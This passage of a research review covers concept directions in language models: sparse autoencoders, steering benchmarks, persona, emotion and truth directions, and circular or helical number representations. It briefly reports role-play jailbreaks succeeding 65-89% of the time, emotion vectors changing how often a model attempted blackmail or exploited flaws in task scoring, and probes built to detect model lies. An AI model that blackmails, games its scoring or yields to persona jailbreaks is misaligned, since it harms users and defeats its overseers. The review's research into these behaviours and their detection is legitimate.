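With all these methods, a researcher has to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces directions from ordinary text without labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which around ten were active at a time. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

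z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

where x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ sets small values to zero. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of active features.

Each feature therefore has two vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend the decoder's vector as the concept direction because the encoder has to detect the feature among others that interfere with it, so its weights may include corrections for them. The two vectors in the covariance example differ for the same reason.

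To steer, they set feature f to a chosen value α and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Working through the formulas, this replaces x with

x + (α − z_f)d_f

where d_f is the feature's decoder vector. It is ordinary steering, but with less added when the feature is already active.

To work out what each feature represents, researchers usually have another language model read texts on which the feature is active and write a label. A poor label can make a good direction look useless. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept a researcher wants.

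SAEs can also help decompose a direction found by another method. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) paired activations from unsafe responses with the most similar activations from safe ones and trained a small SAE on the differences. It found that the difference-of-means vector for "unsafe" also contained components related to rejecting requests. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, which suggests that the original vector mixed several concepts.

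### Learning a subspace by swapping

Another approach tests how individual activations affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark ran a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto and saved its activations. They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" instead, which made the statement false, and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding saved one. Where this moved the model towards answering "TRUE", the activation held information that the model used. This method identifies the layers and tokens that hold the information, but not a direction that represents it.

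Distributed alignment search swaps only part of the activation. It learns a small set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix R, and replaces the base prompt's activation with

h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts R until the swap produces the output that would be correct if only the concept had changed. The method needs pairs of prompts for which that output is known. R is a single direction when it has one column, and with more columns the same procedure can find a plane or a larger subspace.

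Training selects R for its effect on the output, so it can find a subspace that the model does not normally use. Suppose activations differ along u when the concept changes, but u has no effect on later layers. Suppose also that a perpendicular direction w affects later layers but doesn't vary with the concept. If the source and base activations differ by c·u, swapping along (u + w)/√2 adds (c/2)(u + w) to the base activation. The w component changes the output, although neither u nor w carries the concept to the output. Swapping along u and w separately reveals this, because neither swap changes the output.

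### Checking a direction

A direction can fit the data it was extracted from by tracking something other than the concept, such as vocabulary. One test is to apply it to a topic absent from that data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. These probes classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, which is hard to explain by vocabulary.

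The probes might have detected probable text instead of true text. A test of this explanation used probes trained on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan", tend to be improbable.

Each activation in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can typically separate any 4,000 activations perfectly, even when the labels are meaningless. To test for memorization, a researcher can give each word a random control label, keep it the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. If the control probe does nearly as well as the original probe on new sentences, high accuracy on the real labels may only show that the original probe has memorized words.

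Steering needs a different control, because adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of each contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector with that of random vectors of equal length, and subtracted the random vectors' average effect. They then checked whether the CAA vector's effect followed an answer's meaning or the letter labeling it.

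One study extracted steering vectors using questions about whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. With the same lettering, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. The researchers then moved every answer to a different letter without changing the vectors. Steering still favoured the old letter, by 3.00 in one arrangement and 3.07 in the other, and pushed slightly against the intended meaning, by 0.33 and 0.97. The vectors had seemed to control judgments about social norms, but they mostly controlled which letter the model chose.

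The letter effect appeared mainly in later layers, and a component with 15.4% of the vectors' squared length produced 96.3% of the effect. But vectors for another dataset of moral judgments followed the meaning more than the letter. The original CAA recipe uses answer letters, so anyone who follows it needs to repeat the test with the letters changed.

The layer and steering strength need to be chosen on separate data from the final test. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. Stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction. In earlier layers, steering beyond a certain strength also made the concept less evident. Strengths are hard to compare across layers and models because activations differ in length, so Hiramatsu and colleagues set each vector's length to a fixed fraction of the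 average activation's length.

Even when an intervention succeeds, the direction may represent a closely correlated concept instead of the intended one. Marks and Tegmark applied a difference-of-means direction for likely text to statements about Spanish words, and it closed 70% of the gap from false to true in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset.

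### How the methods compare

AxBench compares extraction methods on 500 concepts in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had a language model write responses containing it, and extracted a direction from 144 examples. They measured detection by how often a text with the concept scored higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

For steering, another model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The prompting baseline simply told the model to include the concept. Averages over two layers in each model were:

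| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but scored less than half as much on steering, as expected from the covariance example. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector for both detection and steering. It was the only steering method to score close to prompting, mostly in the smaller model.

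The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. The SAE scores partly reflect poor labels. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these often describe particular words instead of broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen returned to that problem in 2026. They matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best 50 matches per site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA, a method that retrains a small number of added weights, had scored in AxBench. Steering still scored below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so some of the improvement probably came from easier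 concepts. The result shows that good features exist for some concepts, but not that an SAE will have one for any concept a user chooses.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on more practical tasks in three models with eight or nine billion weights. In one task, they extracted vectors from questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then steered the models on new questions without the instruction. With the best steering method for each model, the models followed 28% to 39% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% to 96% with prompting. No steering method got a model to end its response with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!"

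AxBench's ranking of the methods did not hold on this task in Qwen3-8B, where CAA, PCA, LAT and the linear probe all scored between 38% and 39.3%, with the probe slightly ahead. Difference of means is therefore a sensible first choice for steering, but not always the best one.

Steering sometimes had severe side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the probe shortened the model's reasoning on mathematics problems by 23% but reduced its accuracy from 51% to 34%. Prompting shortened the reasoning by 30% and kept accuracy at 47%. Steering had small advantages on other tasks. LAT was slightly better than prompting at getting two of the models to recognize unsafe actions. With the best steering methods, models also completed more multi-turn tasks with tools than they did with prompting, but they completed at most 10.5% of them.

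Prompting has an advantage over steering because developers train these models to follow instructions. A prompt can also affect each token differently, which may help, while most steering methods add the same vector at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained small models to imitate the effect of successful prompts by adjusting a steering vector's strength at each token. This method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench but did worse on IFEval, which has more complex instructions.

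### Between directions and text

Optimization can also run in reverse, from a vector to a prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) extracted a vector for answering in German by taking the difference of means between matched German and English examples. It then searched for a string of tokens to append to the prompt, changing them step by step until the activations matched those the vector would have produced. The resulting string reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and worked well on other prompts and models. The method starts from a known direction, so it doesn't discover new ones, but it shows that an ordinary input can have almost the same effect as this vector.

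Other tools describe activations in words, so that a researcher doesn't need to choose a concept in advance.

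## Which high-level concepts have been found as directions

Most of the evidence for concept directions comes from researchers who chose a concept and then looked for its direction, for concepts as different as latitude and desperation. Some studies show only that a concept can be read from the model's activations. In others, researchers also intervene to show that the model uses the concept.

### Early results

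Tigges and colleagues looked for representations of movie-review sentiment in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, all small by current standards. Lee and colleagues, summarizing this study and a related one, report that reading and steering sentiment both worked best in the middle layers.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 and Pythia models to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. The probes' accuracy levelled off about halfway through the layers. These results are good evidence that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the models use it.

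In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they raised its activation, the model's answers focused more on the bridge. They also reported features for security flaws in code and for deception. In the same year, Arditi and colleagues reported a direction for refusal.

### Political perspective

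Political scientists use voting records to score US lawmakers on a scale called DW-NOMINATE, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models represent something like this scale. They studied Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, which have about seven billion weights each. For each of 552 politicians, they gave the models a prompt that ended "In 2019, [name] said that" and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head (1,024 in Llama-2-7b-chat), they trained a separate linear regression to predict the politician's score from that head's output.

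The researchers trained linear probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. In each model, predictions from the best attention head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, and most of the heads that predicted well were in the middle layers. Non-linear probes did about as well. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

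A probe could achieve much of the 0.85 correlation just by separating the American parties, which barely overlap on this scale. With two parties of equal size, a probe that put every Democrat to the left of every Republican and ordered each party at random would score about 0.75. If the Llama probe separated the parties perfectly, its 0.854 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party.

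The models may also have memorized the scores, which are public. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The average prediction of the 32 best heads correlated with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. Memorized voting scores can't explain this, although the models could still have learned each outlet's reputation.

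To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added the probes' weights to the outputs of the best heads while the models wrote about nine issues, such as gun control. The models produced 1,134 essays at different steering strengths. GPT-4o and a politically mixed group of ten people rated essays for slant. Steering moved the slant in the intended direction on every issue, though more reliably on some than on others. Steering towards liberal positions also made the essays longer on some issues, and very strong steering made the text incoherent.

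A single axis may also be too simple to represent political views. A person can be conservative about taxes and liberal about immigration, and an average of the two describes neither view. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that single-axis analyses can confuse different concepts, so they use several dimensions.

### Personas

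A persona is the character a model plays when it replies. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can still play other characters. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), earlier work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors showed that directions can control individual character traits. It also showed that training a model to be an assistant can move it along these directions, often unexpectedly.

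Lu and colleagues looked for the directions that distinguish whole characters. They used three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles ranging from "consultant" to "leviathan". Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five instructions for playing it. Another model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over those answers for each role.

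Principal component analysis of these role vectors gave a similar first component in all three models. Assistant-like roles such as "reviewer" were at one end, and fantastical ones such as "bard" and "ghost" were at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models, and Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to those of the other two.

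The ordinary assistant lay close to one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer normally named the company that developed it. With steering, its answer was São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

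Steering towards the assistant substantially reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks asked the model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests, and they worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering. When steering prevented a harmful response, the model usually gave harmless advice instead of refusing.

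Constant steering changes every activation, including those that are already normal. Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection on the axis is too low:

h ← h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 3, an activation with a projection of 1 moves up by two units and one with a projection of 5 stays the same. In Llama, they applied the cap at 16 of the 80 layers. Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Llama and Qwen without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. They chose the setting partly by its results on these tests, so it may perform somewhat worse on new ones.

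Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant when helping with code, but moved away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The further they had moved, the more likely they were to answer a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone does not determine harmfulness, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant and only "demon" led to many harmful answers.

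Some of this structure exists before assistant training. When the researchers passed the same conversations through the base version of Gemma, which had not had that training, the main components were nearly identical to those in the assistant-trained version. Steering base models towards the assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the activations over each word's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. Most of their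 results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The resulting emotion vectors activated on text that described an emotional situation without naming the emotion. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, and only the dose changed between prompts. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000. The difference appeared in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context.

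The first principal component of the emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since word embeddings might show the same structure.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) supports that caution. It repeated the story experiment with word embeddings, which ignore context, and used different stories because Anthropic had not released its own. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to identify its emotion, even for stories on new topics and stories written without naming the emotion. One of Anthropic's stories about desperation shows how this can happen. In it, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that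 often appear near "desperate" in other text.

The story results therefore show little more than that the model represents word associations. Word associations are less able to explain the Tylenol test, because its prompts differ by only one digit. Steering provides the best evidence that the vectors affect the model's behavior.

For that experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. They then steered the activations on half of the activities, using vectors half as long as an average activation. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time against some alternative, it would choose it about 77% of the time with the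 "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

The researchers tested 35 vectors, and their effects closely followed how each emotion's reading had correlated with the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85). Steering this strong could also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to emotion, but general disruption would not produce so close a match. The vectors also influenced how often the model attempted blackmail or exploited flaws in a task's scoring. The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

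The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood. The researchers also trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotion when it was hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. Depending on the scenario, it identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of test cases, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data.

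### Concept hierarchies

Many concepts contain others, as Eastern Asia contains Japan and Japan contains Osaka. Park and colleagues found right angles between such concepts using the unembedding vectors of single words. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at intermediate layers and included multi-word names, such as "Babe Ruth". They studied locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They kept only relations that the model had already learned.

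Their method approximates what the model does between two layers when it completes a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". If s is the activation for "Osaka" and o is the later activation for "Japan", the approximation is

o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated the matrix W by averaging derivatives of the model's computation over many examples. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations of places:

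v = W†(o − b)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy had its own map.

Sakata and colleagues read the parent of a place or person by picking the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was right 52% of the time for research topics and up to 93% for organizations. They also edited activations to test whether the model uses these directions. For example, they would subtract the France direction from the activation for "Paris", add the Germany direction, and check whether the model then assigned a higher probability to "Germany" than to "France". These edits succeeded 35% of the time for research topics and up to 67% for locations. Edits using directions made by averaging the activations of each parent's members succeeded only 5% to 42% of the time.

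In Qwen3 14B, the largest model, the method found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but editing the activation changed the model's prediction only 12% of the time. These directions therefore capture little of what the model uses to name an organism's group.

The method worked best when W† had about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have several thousand. The hierarchy therefore takes up a small subspace, in which each parent has its own direction. These subspaces differ between domains. A map trained on one domain could often identify parents in another, but edits based on it worked much less often, and for some pairs almost never.

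Sakata and colleagues also report that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. They compared the parents' directions using a mathematical description of how a set of points clusters and forms loops. By this measure, two domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5 apart, while a domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text were about 4.3 apart. Some of this difference may come from the method, because W† was applied to the parents' directions but not to the nouns' activations. Applying it to both would give a fairer baseline.

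Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a different way to build hierarchies from directions. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where activations pass the thresholds for all its attributes. Birds of prey have the attributes of birds plus "can hunt", so their region lies inside the region for birds. If this is right, a model needs directions only for attributes, and the hierarchy follows from how the attributes' regions overlap.

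### Truth and what usually accompanies it

Truth is a harder case because a probe trained to detect it could instead learn one of the many properties that correlate with it. True statements tend to be more probable and closer to what the listener expects. In natural text, truth also correlates with style, topic and how often people repeat a claim, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out.

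Adding "not" to statements helps separate truth from what people commonly say. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation was −0.89.

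Simple algebra shows how a probe can go wrong here. Suppose true and false statements differ along a truth direction t, and closely associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", shift activations along a perpendicular direction a. In plain statements, true ones contain associated words, so the difference of means is t + a. In negated statements, it is the false ones that do, so the difference is t − a. The dot product of the two is

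(t + a)·(t − a) = ‖t‖² − ‖a‖²

If the association signal is stronger than the truth signal, the dot product of the directions for plain and negated statements is negative, and a probe trained on plain statements will classify true negated statements as false. If the two signals are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular. If the truth signal is stronger, the probe also works on negated statements. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels the association signal and leaves the truth signal.

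Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for plain and negated statements in LLaMA-2-13B were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes trained on plain facts classified such facts nearly perfectly from the fourth layer, but between layers 4 and 10 they got almost all negated facts backwards. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Larger models may have a more general representation of truth. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements had opposite truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B but shared one in LLaMA-2-70B.

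Chat models add another complication. Developers train them both to answer truthfully and to follow instructions, so the true answer is usually also the one the model is most likely to give. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can distinguish the true answer from the likely one. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

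In this test, an answer counts as false if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant with no reason to lie. A probe that tracks the beliefs of a character the model is playing fails the test, although it might be useful for studying role-play.

In the original data, the instructions alone reveal which answers are false, because only the characters give them. von Klinski and colleagues therefore also put both answers after the same character's instructions. They built three further tests in which truth goes against another property:

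- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer ignores the instruction, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

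The table shows scores for five linear probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Same character | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
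| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four probes look similar on the original data. But the "Did you lie?" probe falls below chance when both answers follow the same character's instructions, and all four nearly always rank a wrong answer that follows the formatting instruction above a right one that doesn't.

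The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data included plain and negated facts, as the first probe's did, plus questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. Each question appeared with both answers, labelled by whether they were factually correct, so the probe learned to recognize true answers even when they were improbable and went against the instructions.

Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since it trained on examples designed to remove those confounds. The role-play results are more informative, although the true answer there is also unlikely and goes against the instructions. Other confounds probably remain, because in Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

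Dataset design can also prevent a probe from judging an answer by its wording alone. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels so that an answer by itself carries no information about whether it is correct. With yes-or-no questions, for example, "yes" would have to be correct as often as "no".

Other experiments test whether different kinds of truth share a direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in models without chat training, which suggests that chat training separates sycophancy from the rest.

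*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes transfer poorly between tasks in three smaller models, and that the cosine similarities between the probes' weights are mostly below 0.5. Despite the title, a cosine of 0.4 would be far from orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions rarely exceeds 0.05. Correlated noise can also make probe weights differ between tasks, even if truth shifts the activations in the same direction in each task.

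A probe that separates true statements from false ones may still not represent truth well. Some statements are neither, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two-way probes often classified these as true or false with high confidence. It also found that intervening along the difference-of-means direction had the weakest effect of the directions it compared, the opposite of Marks and Tegmark's result in LLaMA-2-13B. One direction with a stronger effect generalized poorly as a probe. The choice of method therefore matters for truth at least as much as for other concepts. A direction that works in one setting can also reverse within a conversation.

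The ratings below take into account both the size of the effects and how well each study rules out other explanations.

| Concept | Model | Readable or used | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Both | Good, in small models |
| Place and time | Llama-2, Pythia | Readable | Good for reading only |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet | Both | Good, for one feature in one model |
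| Political perspective | Three 7B chat models | Both | Moderate; party explains much of the probe's accuracy |
| Assistant persona | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Both | Strong; similar in all three models |
| Emotion concepts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both | Strong for use, weaker for reading |
| Concept hierarchies | Llama 3B and 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B | Both | Moderate; use is weak in Qwen3 14B |
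| Truth of simple statements | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | Both | Moderate; hard to separate from probability |
| Truth during role-play | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | Readable | Moderate; depends heavily on training data |

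## Where one fixed direction is not enough

A single fixed direction can be too simple to describe a concept. The concept's values may lie on a curve instead of a line, the meaning of a direction may change with the context, and a steering vector that works on one input may have the opposite of its intended effect on another.

### Weekdays on a circle

A single direction suits a concept like sentiment, which runs from negative to positive. It suits the days of the week less well because they repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around one circle and the months around another.

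They grouped the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes, rather than starting with a search for weekdays. An SAE could rebuild a circle from two perpendicular features, but both would be active at almost every point. The penalty on active features therefore favours a larger set of similar features spread around the circle, and their similarity puts them in the same group.

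A two-dimensional plot does not prove that a feature needs two dimensions, because it might simply combine two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts are never active together. Separate directions for dog breeds would qualify if each text mentioned only one breed.

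A circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius one, if a = 0.6, then b can only be 0.8 or −0.8, so the parts are not independent. The parts are also both non-zero at almost every point on the circle. Rotating the circle does not change either result.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band:

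M = max over v, c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here f is the feature's value, v and c set the band's direction and position, and ε = 0.1 sets its width. If the seven days were at the corners of a regular heptagon and equally common, the band could hold at most two of them, and M would be about 0.29. A feature that can't be split should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among 1,000 feature groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th on a combined score, the years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the months ranked 28th. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, so it is unclear how common such features are.

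### Adding days by rotation

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and put day α at the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Each day is then about 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. To go forward β days, multiply the point by the rotation matrix

R = [cos(2πβ/7), −sin(2πβ/7); sin(2πβ/7), cos(2πβ/7)]

Friday is at 206 degrees. Five more days add 257 degrees, which makes 463. Subtracting a full turn leaves 103 degrees, which is Wednesday's position.

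No fixed vector can represent "the next day", because adding it seven times would have to lead back to the starting day, and only the zero vector does that. No fixed vector can represent "opposite" for the same reason. A vector that moves one day forward can also move another day backward. The step from Monday at (1, 0) to Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), gives (−0.60, −0.19), which is closest to Friday.

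Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

For the intervention, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's token to the right point on the circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

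These experiments show that later computations use the starting day encoded in the circle, but not that the model adds days by rotating the circle. At least one model instead adds days using its representation of ordinary numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They approximated the activation for a number a by

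h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first entry grows steadily with a, and each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. With a single circle, the numbers would wind around a straight axis like a spiral staircase, which is why the researchers call the shape a helix.

The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, at 36 degrees per unit. On this circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with period 100 distinguishes 15 from 5 or 25. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add this way, with attention heads copying both numbers' helices to the last token and feedforward layers combining them into the helix for the sum.

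Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on an addition problem and replacing the activation for the first number with the helix approximation of a different number. This raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21. The real activation for the new number raised it by 8.34, and an approximation from nine principal components, the same as the number of terms in the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the helix probably misses some of the structure.

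*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same number features for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The best evidence comes from swapping part of an activation between prompts. When the researchers moved the subspace holding the answer from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output the total before its conversion to a month. Two month questions whose answer was March could therefore produce 3 or 15, depending on their totals. The model output the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Moving the answer to "6+8=", which is 14, into a month question made the model answer "February".

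The addition happens at the last token, in the feedforward part of layer 18. A circle for the answer becomes readable at that token only at layers 22 to 25. In the feedforward part of layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

Combining two angles requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Each neuron in this part of the model multiplies two values computed from the activation. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the starting month, day or hour, and the other depends on how much to add.

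Llama-3.1-8B rotates circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and only questions that count forwards, so another model, such as Mistral 7B, might still rotate its weekday circle.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

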